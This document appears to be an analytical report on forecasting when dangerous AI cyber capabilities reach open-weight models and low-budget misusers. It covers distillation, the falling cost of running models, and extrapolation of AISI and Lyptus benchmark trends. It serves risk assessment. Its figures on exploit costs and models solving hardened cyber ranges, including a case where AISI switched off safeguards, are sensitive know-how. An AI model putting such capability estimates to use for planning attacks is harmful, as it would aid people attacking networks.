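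Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, then published the weights on 28 August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI governance, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai also planned to limit sensitive exploit functions to vetted partners, and replaced the MIT License with its own licence. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that the new licence requires some large hosting companies to pass a Z.ai security review. This may influence law-abiding hosts, but it won't hinder a misuser who downloads the model and ignores the licence.

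In July, scaling01 projected that Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview's general ability around 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval from late October to April. GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in August but was still behind on the broader Cyber-ECI, so the projection wasn't clearly wrong about general ability. As a forecast for browser exploits, its central date would have been four months late.

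In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reported that Moonshot had made a model that scored only a few points below Mythos 5 on a major cyber benchmark, although the company had removed dangerous cyber material from the training data. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported the same month that Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, MiniMax announced M4 and promised to release its weights later.

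### Why Chinese developers stay close

Chinese companies have kept up with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To predict whether Chinese companies can continue to keep up, a forecaster needs to know what has made up for their shortfall in computing power.

Epoch AI considers training on other models' outputs the most convincing explanation, and guesses that it lets a company reach broadly similar ability with several times less computing. The method needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It works less well for small models. A model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on R1's answers, scored 73% on the mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%. One with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

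Distillation doesn't explain GLM-5.3's performance well. Opus 4.6, the Claude model that Z.ai's staff turned to after failing with Fable, did worse than GLM-5.3 on Anthropic's private exploit test. A distilled model can outperform its teacher only by learning something elsewhere, so Z.ai's own post-training probably supplied much of the improvement. But Anthropic may have missed some distillation, and it can't observe what Z.ai took from other companies' models.

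scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation in the trends and found that Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index had outpaced American progress since about August to October 2025. This fits distillation, but it also fits training for the index's tests, a lucky period, or the plain fact that following is easier than leading. The writer doesn't consider it a good estimate.

After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several laboratories copied the idea and built their own within months. Academics similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a company that learnt the method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model. American companies can also copy ideas from the papers that Chinese companies publish.

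DeepSeek has invented methods that save memory and computing, and Moonshot says it raised its computing efficiency by 250%, a figure Xinhua took from the company's own statement. Scarcity gives these companies a reason to try risky ideas. But richer companies can adopt any published method and run it on ten times the hardware. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, such as the Transformer design used in modern language models, help more at larger scale. Efficiency helps to explain R1's low price better than it explains why Chinese models trail US ones by a steady margin.

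DeepSeek's inventions are evidence that its researchers are very good, which may explain why it did better than other Chinese companies with similar resources. But the evidence that talent closes the gap with American companies is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

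Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from keeping pace, partly because they can rent computers abroad or buy smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks the overall gap in computing has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the lag in capability has too, but it expects American spending on data centres to widen the computing gap. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. New US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 limit Chinese organisations' remote use of advanced chips, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026).

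M4 came out weeks after those rules, and Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* presents it as proof that Chinese companies can work around them. The state newspaper reports that each Huawei chip ran M4 as fast as Nvidia's GB300 ran smaller rival models. That result is about running a finished model, not training one. Training takes months, so MiniMax probably did most of it before the rules applied. Models that start training in 2027 will be a better test of whether Chinese companies can work around the rules.

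Caution at US laboratories may also make their lead over Chinese ones look smaller than it is. scaling01 argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty about cyber and weapons risks. Cloutier and colleagues reply that this is nothing new, since OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and Anthropic had Mythos for perhaps 114 days before releasing Fable. Both can be right, because withholding models makes the lag look shorter in every period but doesn't explain why it would shrink.

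Most of these causes help a company follow the leaders but not overtake them. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, therefore expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", and to stay closest to the leading models in coding, where public data and automatic checking make training easier. Exploits can also be checked automatically, so open-weight models may stay closer in cyber skills than in biology.

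### Unlisted developers and changes of release policy

A forecaster can't name the next DeepSeek but can assign a probability to developers not on their list. Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one listed developer crosses a threshold by a certain date, and a 15% chance that at least one other developer does. If the two are independent, the chance that someone crosses it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.85, or 66%. The 15% shouldn't shrink just because the list grows, since new companies keep entering the field. Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three large Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry, comparable to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, are now developing their own models from scratch.

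A second forecast, based on the record of the best open-weight model from any developer, can check the reserve. That record already includes past newcomers, so if the second forecast gives an earlier date than the company-by-company one, the difference roughly measures what the list of companies leaves out. Company previews also help, as they did in the weeks before R1.

A forecast needs a separate probability that a company will release a model's weights, because the company can reach a capability threshold and keep them private. Companies often change their release policies. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to release its next generation closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases that spring, but in July it announced that it would open its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8.

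More companies may stop releasing their best models openly because they need revenue. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, described Z.ai as being on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing", according to eWeek, and 72news.ru reports that MiniMax's shares had fallen by more than 90% before M4. Officials currently favour openness, and made open source a theme of the World Internet Conference in November, which a Chinese regulator co-hosts. That could change if an open-weight model helped someone attack Chinese targets.

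Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of reaching a capability threshold by June, and an 80% chance of publishing the model's weights if they do. Each then has a 40% chance of releasing an open-weight model above the threshold. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one does so. If commercial pressure halves each developer's chance of publishing, this falls to 49%. A government ban would stop all three at once, so including more developers in the forecast would not reduce its effect. A 10% chance of a ban lowers the 78% to about 71%.

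Stopping open releases would delay the next crossing date for people who rely on downloads, but they would keep every model already published and could go on improving them. Such improvements can be large. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than tripled its two-hour exploit count without using a new base model, and GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. Other groups could do the same without Z.ai's permission if they had its training methods and enough computers.

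## What a fixed budget can buy

Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running it costs money. Users pay a host for each token or pay for their own computers, and a long job can consume tens of millions of tokens. Two people with access to the same models may have different capabilities because one can spend more.

### The budget-limited frontier

The budget-limited frontier is the highest capability that a given sum can buy at a given time:

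F(b, t) = the best result that any model accessible at time t can produce for a total cost of b or less

The cost covers every token the job uses, including those used in failed attempts. F can't fall as the budget b rises, because someone with $100 can choose to spend only $10. With an unlimited budget, F equals the most that the accessible models can do. The best-so-far series M is probably close to that maximum, but it is hard to tell how close because testers set different spending limits.

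In a hypothetical example, three models attempt the same dangerous job, and their scores depend on how much the user spends:

| Spending on the job | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed model | 5 | 30 | 65 | 85 |
| Large downloadable model | 20 | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| Small model | 35 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| F (best of the three) | 35 | 48 | 65 | 85 |

The closed model is best for anyone with $100 or more, the downloadable one for someone with $10, and the small one for someone with $1. If the threshold is 70, only someone with $1,000 crosses it.

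A cheap model can also outperform an expensive one on the same budget by making more attempts. Suppose an expensive model costs $50 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a cheap one costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time. For $10, the cheap model gets five attempts and a 41% chance of at least one success, while the expensive one can't complete a single attempt. For $100, the expensive model gets two attempts and an 84% chance, while the cheap one gets 50 attempts and a chance above 99%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is unsafe for hard tasks, because a cheap model that can't do the task will fail all 50 attempts.

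In real tests, too, the best model can depend on the budget. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro under a $10 limit per task but did far better without it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost and accuracy of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. As of November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and medium cost were open-weight, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates.

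*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws a similar frontier, with budget on one axis and time horizon on the other. It gives two reasons why leading models are getting more expensive to run. They now take on longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they use more computing relative to what a person would charge. Either can put a job out of reach for a misuser with $10. The distinction matters to someone who could hire an expert instead, because $1,000 is a good price for a month of skilled work but not for an afternoon of it.

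### Spending curves in cyber tests

The clearest published example of how a dangerous skill grows with spending comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research company that measured cyber time horizons on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million.

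Raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens multiplied the horizon by 3.4. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress. An analyst who used only the two-million-token result would have underestimated what a well-funded group could do by nearly a model generation.

Some of the gain from the larger token budget may have come from a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed at two million tokens. Earlier successes still counted, so the comparison mixes the effect of a larger budget with the effect of a retry. A cleaner test would rerun every task at both limits.

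AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks. It says that without the limit, the newest models' success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours. Because of the token limit, the published horizons measure what the models can do for a user with a small budget.

A larger budget doesn't necessarily change how models rank. AISI repeated its comparison of open-weight and closed models on the full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. All the models did better, but the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

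AISI also published what its July 2026 tests cost at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |
| Average narrow task, against the model it was paired with | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

For $10, someone could buy about 12 million tokens from either Opus model, 22 million from GLM-5.2, or eight complete runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 made the same progress as Opus 4.6 for roughly half the money until it stalled at step 11 of "The Last Ones". Beyond that step, only Opus 4.6, the closed model, was worth paying for, as in the hypothetical table.

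AISI calculated the per-task prices only for tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. This leaves out harder tasks, on which a cheap model might fail repeatedly and an expensive one might be the only choice. The two pairs also used different sets of tasks, so the $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and the $12.50 for Opus 4.5 don't show which is cheaper. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, whose charges may differ from the advertised prices.

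Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser produced working exploits at roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's estimate that one person could process a month's worth of security patches for "a few thousand dollars". These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is the price of one exploit and the second is the price of processing a month's patches. Both are trivial for a state or an organised criminal group, significant for a lone amateur, and far above the $10 a curious teenager might spend.

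### The access effect and the performance effect

As computing becomes cheaper and methods improve, both ends of the market gain. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a curve that relates the money spent on training a model to its performance:

performance = f_a( f_h( investment ) )

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, better algorithms improve f_a, and either improvement shifts the whole curve of performance against spending.

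That shift has two effects. A given level of performance now needs less money, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017, and by 2021 it cost $5. A given amount of money also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. This applies to the biggest spenders too, so they are the first to reach new capabilities.

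Their main example has three actors: a leading developer, a smaller company and an individual. A model gains a dangerous "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At the start none of the three can afford it. After one round of improvements the developer can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual can. By the time the company reaches X, the developer may already have a more dangerous Capability Y. A forecaster can therefore learn when a danger first exists from the date the leading developer reaches the capability, and how quickly others will reach it from the rate of improvement.

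Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from improvements, and that people can use only models they train themselves, and then relax these assumptions. Leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead, and they often keep their best methods secret. Releasing model weights helps others catch up, because one company pays for the training, as with GLM-5.3, and everyone else, including criminals, pays only to run the model.

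For most misusers, the relevant curve is therefore the one for running models, and the same two effects apply to it. If every price in the hypothetical table fell tenfold, $100 would buy the score of 85 that had cost $1,000. The person with $1,000 would gain little from cheaper tokens if 85 were already close to the model's limit. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling, and it lets smaller spenders catch up. Usually, though, a better model arrives and the biggest spenders move ahead again.

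Defenders gain from the performance effect too. A large company can run many copies of a strong model to look for vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models find them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every domain, because someone with an excellent model for predicting toxicity may still not find an antidote to a poison that a slightly worse model helped to design.

### How fast prices fall

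Published estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper run from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. They measure different things.

Estimates based on token prices show the fastest declines in cost. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which later models matched the scores of past leading models on six benchmarks. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching that score fell 40-fold per year, and that the rate across all the milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. It cautioned that the steepest falls came from the latest year of its data and might not last.

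Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job when models use different numbers of tokens. If a new model costs a twentieth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens, the cost of the job only halves. Token prices can also hide a fall in cost. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI put the general trend at very roughly a five- to tenfold fall per year.

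Using a more systematic method, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group also estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, and they restricted their main estimate to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They attribute the gap between their estimate and the 900-fold figure to counting the tokens used, covering a later period and including many more models.

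The rate of decline also differed by level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Newly reached abilities may therefore become cheap faster than old ones, which would make high prices less likely to keep a new dangerous capability scarce.

Two other estimates are higher. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a LessWrong post based on two coding benchmarks, implies a fall of about 64-fold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across many models, reasoning settings and token limits.

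*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in price. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices to build an index like those economists use for computers, which estimates the price of a unit of quality across the whole market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%). All of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

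That last result is weaker than it sounds because Zhu had to take each model's token use from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and apply it to every earlier month. The task series also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, and Zhu accepts that they can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

A misuser with a fixed budget wants the cheapest model that can do the job, so the estimates that follow the cheapest adequate model are closer to F than an average over the whole market. Zhu's data are a reason for caution about those estimates, because the lowest price per token among models in the top quarter of ability by the standard of January 2025 fell by a factor of only 2.3 a year, though this figure is very uncertain. It may be lower than the factors of five or ten partly because newer models need fewer tokens, and partly because prices may have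 stopped falling so quickly.

The comparison also supports the objection that capability scales rank models more reliably than they measure the distances between them. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed. But the estimated fall in price shrank under all three of Zhu's methods for handling measurement error, and by more than half under two of them.

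A reasonable central estimate is that the cost of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, with a fall of about twofold as a slow case.

### The delay for someone with less money

These rates determine how long a poorer actor must wait. Suppose a result costs c today and its cost falls by a factor of g every year. After T years it costs c / g^T. Someone with one hundredth of the money needed today can afford it when g^T = 100. In general, for a budget r times smaller:

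delay in years = ln r / ln g

| Yearly fall in cost | Estimate it corresponds to | Delay with one hundredth of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, price per token across the market | 9.0 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, cost per task | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold | Between the 40-fold and 64-fold estimates above | 1.2 years |

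If costs fall tenfold a year, an exploit that cost $1,000 in October 2026 would cost $10 in October 2028. The delay before a poorer actor can afford what a richer one already can depends only on the ratio of their budgets, so a group with $10,000 would also trail one with $1 million by two years. The delay grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so errors in the ratio change it little. If the richer actor had 200 times the money instead of 100, the delay would grow by less than four months.

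The Lyptus result gives a rough check on the formula. A fivefold difference in token allowance made a difference of about ten months. The formula gives the same delay if costs fall about sevenfold a year, which is within the range from Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement may be partly luck, because the horizon gain included retries and the cost of a fixed number of tokens varies between models.

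This delay overlaps with the lag of open-weight models. If an open-weight model matches a closed one after six months, and the capability takes two years to become affordable, the poorer actor waits about two years in total rather than two and a half, because prices keep falling while the open-weight developers catch up.

The formula assumes that the cost of the newest results stays constant, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks was rising by three- to eighteenfold a year. (OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in one 2024 test of its o3 model.) If each year's best result costs h times as much at first as the previous year's, someone with a fixed budget moves through the levels of capability more slowly than the leaders do:

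speed at a fixed budget / speed of the leaders = ln g / (ln g + ln h)

If costs fall tenfold a year after release and the initial cost triples every year, an actor with a fixed budget progresses at about two-thirds of the leaders' speed, so the gap between them keeps widening. If the two rates are equal, the actor progresses at half the leaders' speed. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond at a constant cost was about half as fast as progress overall. On their mathematics and software benchmarks, rising spending explained much less of the progress. There is too little evidence on cyber capabilities to tell which pattern applies to them.

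Misusers can also increase their budgets. Ten people with $100 each can pool their money, and one person can save up. A criminal with a stolen API key spends the victim's money, so the delay barely applies until someone cancels the key. The formula works best for novices who pay for their own tokens, and for ambitious projects that would strain even a criminal group's funds.

### What runs at home

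Running a model on a home computer costs almost nothing per token beyond electricity, and no host can see the work, but memory and time limit what it can do. At half a byte per parameter, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most about 48 billion parameters, and slightly less after leaving room for the text being processed. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,400 gigabytes. The owner of a single card therefore can't run the strongest open-weight models at a useful speed, even though the files are free.

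Small models improve quickly, however. Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o in May. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that models of this size trail the frontier by a year or less. Small models are better at exam questions than at long operations, where a misuser would most need help, so they probably trail by more than a year on complex cyberattacks.

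For someone running a model on a home computer, the budget is time instead of money. If the computer reads and writes a combined 500 tokens a second, a run of 100 million tokens takes a little over two days. At 50 tokens a second, it takes more than three weeks. That may be acceptable to someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program, but too slow for someone inside a network whose owners are looking for intruders.

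Someone who keeps the same computer also benefits from only part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. At that rate, a job that needs 100 times the computing power of a home user's machine would become feasible on that machine in about 4.2 years, compared with two years at a tenfold annual fall.

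### When money isn't the limit

Many misusers fail because of problems that cheaper tokens don't solve. They may not know what to ask for, how to judge an answer, or how to carry out the offline part of the job. If so, F overstates what they can do, and the delay formula is little help in predicting when they will succeed.

In cybersecurity this objection has weakened within a year. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people used leading chatbots from August 2025 on capture-the-flag exercises. Most novices failed the harder exercises, and even participants with some security background struggled, although they had eight hours. RAND now finds that people with no cyber expertise can solve all of these exercises with AI agents, and that anyone who can install Claude Code can do this. The agent supplies much of the skill that chatbot users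 needed to have themselves. The exercises had no defender, and RAND points out that such tests also ignore how AI helps defenders.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, security researcher Heelan (2026) expects that the number of tokens a state or group can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit its ability to write exploits and break into networks. He offers this as an assumption to prepare for and admits that it may prove wrong. If he is right, money will matter more for skilled groups than it does today, and F will become the main quantity to forecast for them. Such groups could still run short of targets before they run short of tokens, since a group that can handle the proceeds of only ten break-ins has little use for a thousand exploits.

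Cheaper tokens help less in biology, because materials, equipment and skilled labour stay expensive. If a laboratory project needs $50,000 of supplies and $500 of AI use, a hundredfold fall in AI prices lowers the total from $50,500 to $50,005, about 1%. For a software attack that needs $1,000 of AI use and $200 of other spending, the same fall lowers the total from $1,200 to $210. The delay formula is a fair guide to the software attack but not to the laboratory project, because someone with a hundredth of the money couldn't afford the supplies even if tokens were free.

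## Extending the best-so-far series into the future

Tests can measure the best available capability only up to today. To estimate when it will cross a dangerous capability threshold, a forecaster has to extend the series, usually with a straight line:

expected best score = best score now + yearly gain × years ahead

ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. Time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and report the slope as a doubling time.

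### Which models to fit

A forecaster can fit the line to the models that set records, to the top few models at each date, or to every model. The table compares these choices for 42 models from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, all released between August 2025 and May 2026.

| Models in the fit | Number | Points gained per year | Standard error of the gain | Line's height on 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
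| Record-setters | 7 | 13.1 | 0.6 | 159.1 |
| Top three at release | 13 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 158.2 |
| Every model | 42 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 153.6 |

The line through every model has nearly the same slope as the line through the best-so-far models, because small and cheap models improved about as fast as the best ones. The heights of the lines differ much more. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scored 159.4, almost six points above the line through every model. A forecaster who used that line would predict each threshold crossing about five months too late.

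The slopes may differ in other periods. If companies release more small models, the line through every model flattens even if the best models are improving as fast as before. The line through the records can also be too steep, because the highest score tends to rise when more developers compete. If equally good developers' scores have a standard deviation of three points, going from five developers to ten raises the expected best score by about one point. The line through the records includes this one-time gain in the yearly trend.

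Fitting the trend line to the top few models is a reasonable compromise. One lucky score moves this line less than it moves a line fitted to the record scores alone. The line is only about a point too low, and the forecaster can add that back.

The best score rises in steps, with a new leader about every seven weeks, so it crosses a threshold on average three or four weeks after the trend line does.

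### Why records look more certain than they are

The line fitted to the record scores has the smallest standard error in the table even though it uses the fewest models, but that error understates the uncertainty. The usual formula treats each score as an independent draw that could fall on either side of the line, but a record can't fall below the previous one. Selecting only records therefore removes most of the scatter that the formula uses to measure uncertainty.

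Records also share causes. OpenAI set most of the ECI records, often with successive versions of related models. Different companies can make similar advances at about the same time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that by 30 April a second developer's model had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. If the same new methods produced both results, they are closer to one piece of evidence about the trend than two.

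One way to check the trend is to refit the line without each model in turn. A stricter check leaves out a whole developer or generation of models. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, left out single models and single benchmarks, and its overall doubling time changed little. But doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across subjects, so a general trend may not apply to a dangerous skill.

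These checks show whether a past trend depends on a few data points. They can't show whether it will continue.

### From a score to a probability

A forecast needs a probability for each date, which depends on uncertainty about the best score and about the score that corresponds to the threshold. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve:

chance of crossing by a date = Φ( (expected best score − expected threshold score) / √(σ_M² + σ_T²) )

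Here σ_M is the standard deviation of the forecast best score, σ_T is the standard deviation of the threshold score, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

In a hypothetical example, the best model scores 162 today, the yearly gain is 14 points, and the threshold is about 170. The standard deviation is 2 points for today's best score and 3 points for the yearly gain. Irregular progress has a standard deviation of 3 points after one year, which grows with the square root of time. After one year, the forecast's standard deviation, σ_M, is √(2² + 3² + 3²), or about 4.7 points.

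| Time ahead | Expected best score | Chance of crossing if the threshold is exactly 170 | Chance if the threshold is 170 with σ_T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 165.5 | 4% | 21% |
| 6 months | 169 | 38% | 43% |
| 12 months | 176 | 90% | 81% |
| 18 months | 183 | 98% | 95% |

Uncertainty about the threshold makes a crossing much more likely at short horizons and less certain at long ones. It raises the chance of a crossing within three months fivefold, to 21%, because the danger may begin at a lower score than the forecaster expected. It also implies a 7% chance that today's best model is already over the threshold. If evaluators have ruled that out, the forecaster should exclude those cases, which lowers the three-month chance to about 15%.

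The threshold score is the hardest input to estimate, because companies define their thresholds in words. One way is to find the best model a company has placed below the threshold and the first it has placed above it. For OpenAI's Critical cyber level, these are GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI assessed at High, and GPT-6 Astra.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attack workflows, and Astra had 59%. The threshold would therefore lie somewhere between those scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. If every score between 27% and 59% is equally likely to be the threshold, there is about a 30% chance that Mythos 5 had already crossed it in June. This is a rough estimate, since OpenAI considers much more than one test, and CyScenarioBench doesn't directly measure the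 discovery of unknown flaws in real systems.

### AISI's doubling times

Cyber capability is a good test of straight-line forecasts because several groups published trends shortly before large jumps. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its narrow cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time, measured from late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the time horizon would grow eightfold in about 14 months instead of 24.

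Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching eight hours from there takes almost five doublings, which would happen at the start of 2029 with a doubling every eight months, or about September 2027 with one every 4.7 months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

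Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so these dates are somewhat too late. But starting from a model with twice its horizon would make each date only one doubling time earlier. A more serious problem is that six tasks are too few to measure the horizon precisely, especially as AISI has few human timings for them. The size of the miss is therefore uncertain.

The trends gave a useful warning that cyber skills were improving within months, but a defender who relied on the dates they implied would have prepared too late. The UK AI Security Institute called the eight-month figure an estimated upper bound on the doubling time and wrote that its report should not be read as a forecast.

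AISI's checks gave no sign of the coming break in the trend. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 months for the full set. Software trends were similar. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reported 129 days since 2023. This agreement made the past trend more credible, but all three estimates came from the same period of AI development and could miss the same change.

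### Epoch AI and Lyptus

The forecast error was smaller on the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, which would have reached the model's level of exploit skill in November 2026, with a 90% interval from July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Whether such a forecast is useful depends on how early people act on it. A security team that began preparing a year before the November date would have had five months to prepare before Mythos Preview arrived, instead of twelve. A team that began six months before that date would have started in May, after the model's release. For GPT-5.5, either team would have had some time left.

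Lyptus Research's estimate of how fast the cyber horizon is growing depends on the period measured. According to The Decoder, the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The faster rate gives more than four doublings from the start of 2024 to February 2026. At the slower rate, the horizon would have reached the February 2026 level about 18 months later, in August 2027. A forecaster in early 2024 would have predicted an even later date, because the 9.8-month figure includes the faster growth since then. The shorter period gives better dates, but only someone who already believed that progress had sped up would have chosen it.

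A good slope can still produce a bad forecast. Peters (2025), a forerunner of the Lyptus study, found in June 2025 that horizons doubled about every five months and that the best models reached six minutes at 50% success. Extending that trend gives about 18 minutes for February 2026, but Lyptus measured about three hours. The two studies' doubling times are close, so most of the tenfold difference probably comes from their different tasks, human timings and numbers of attempts. At Lyptus's rate, a tenfold error equals about 19 months of progress. Forecasters should therefore never combine the slope from one study with the starting level from another without testing some models on both studies.

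### A test expected to last beyond 2026

Expert judgement can miss a jump too. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed the test every time, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run.

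The test was easier than its designers intended because, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The result is still strong evidence against AISI's prediction, because the prediction was about this test.

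Results on pass-or-fail tests of long attacks are especially hard to forecast. If an attack has 30 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack 4% of the time. That rises to 55% of the time at 98% per step, and 86% at 99.5%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole attack. Tracking the average number of steps completed gives forecasters earlier warning.

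### Allowing for breaks

After a jump, a forecaster has to decide how progress will continue. Suppose the old trend line reaches a threshold in twelve months and a new model is seven months ahead of the line. If progress pauses until the line catches up, the threshold is still twelve months away. If the lead lasts, the threshold is five months away. If the lead lasts and progress also doubles in speed, it is two and a half months away.

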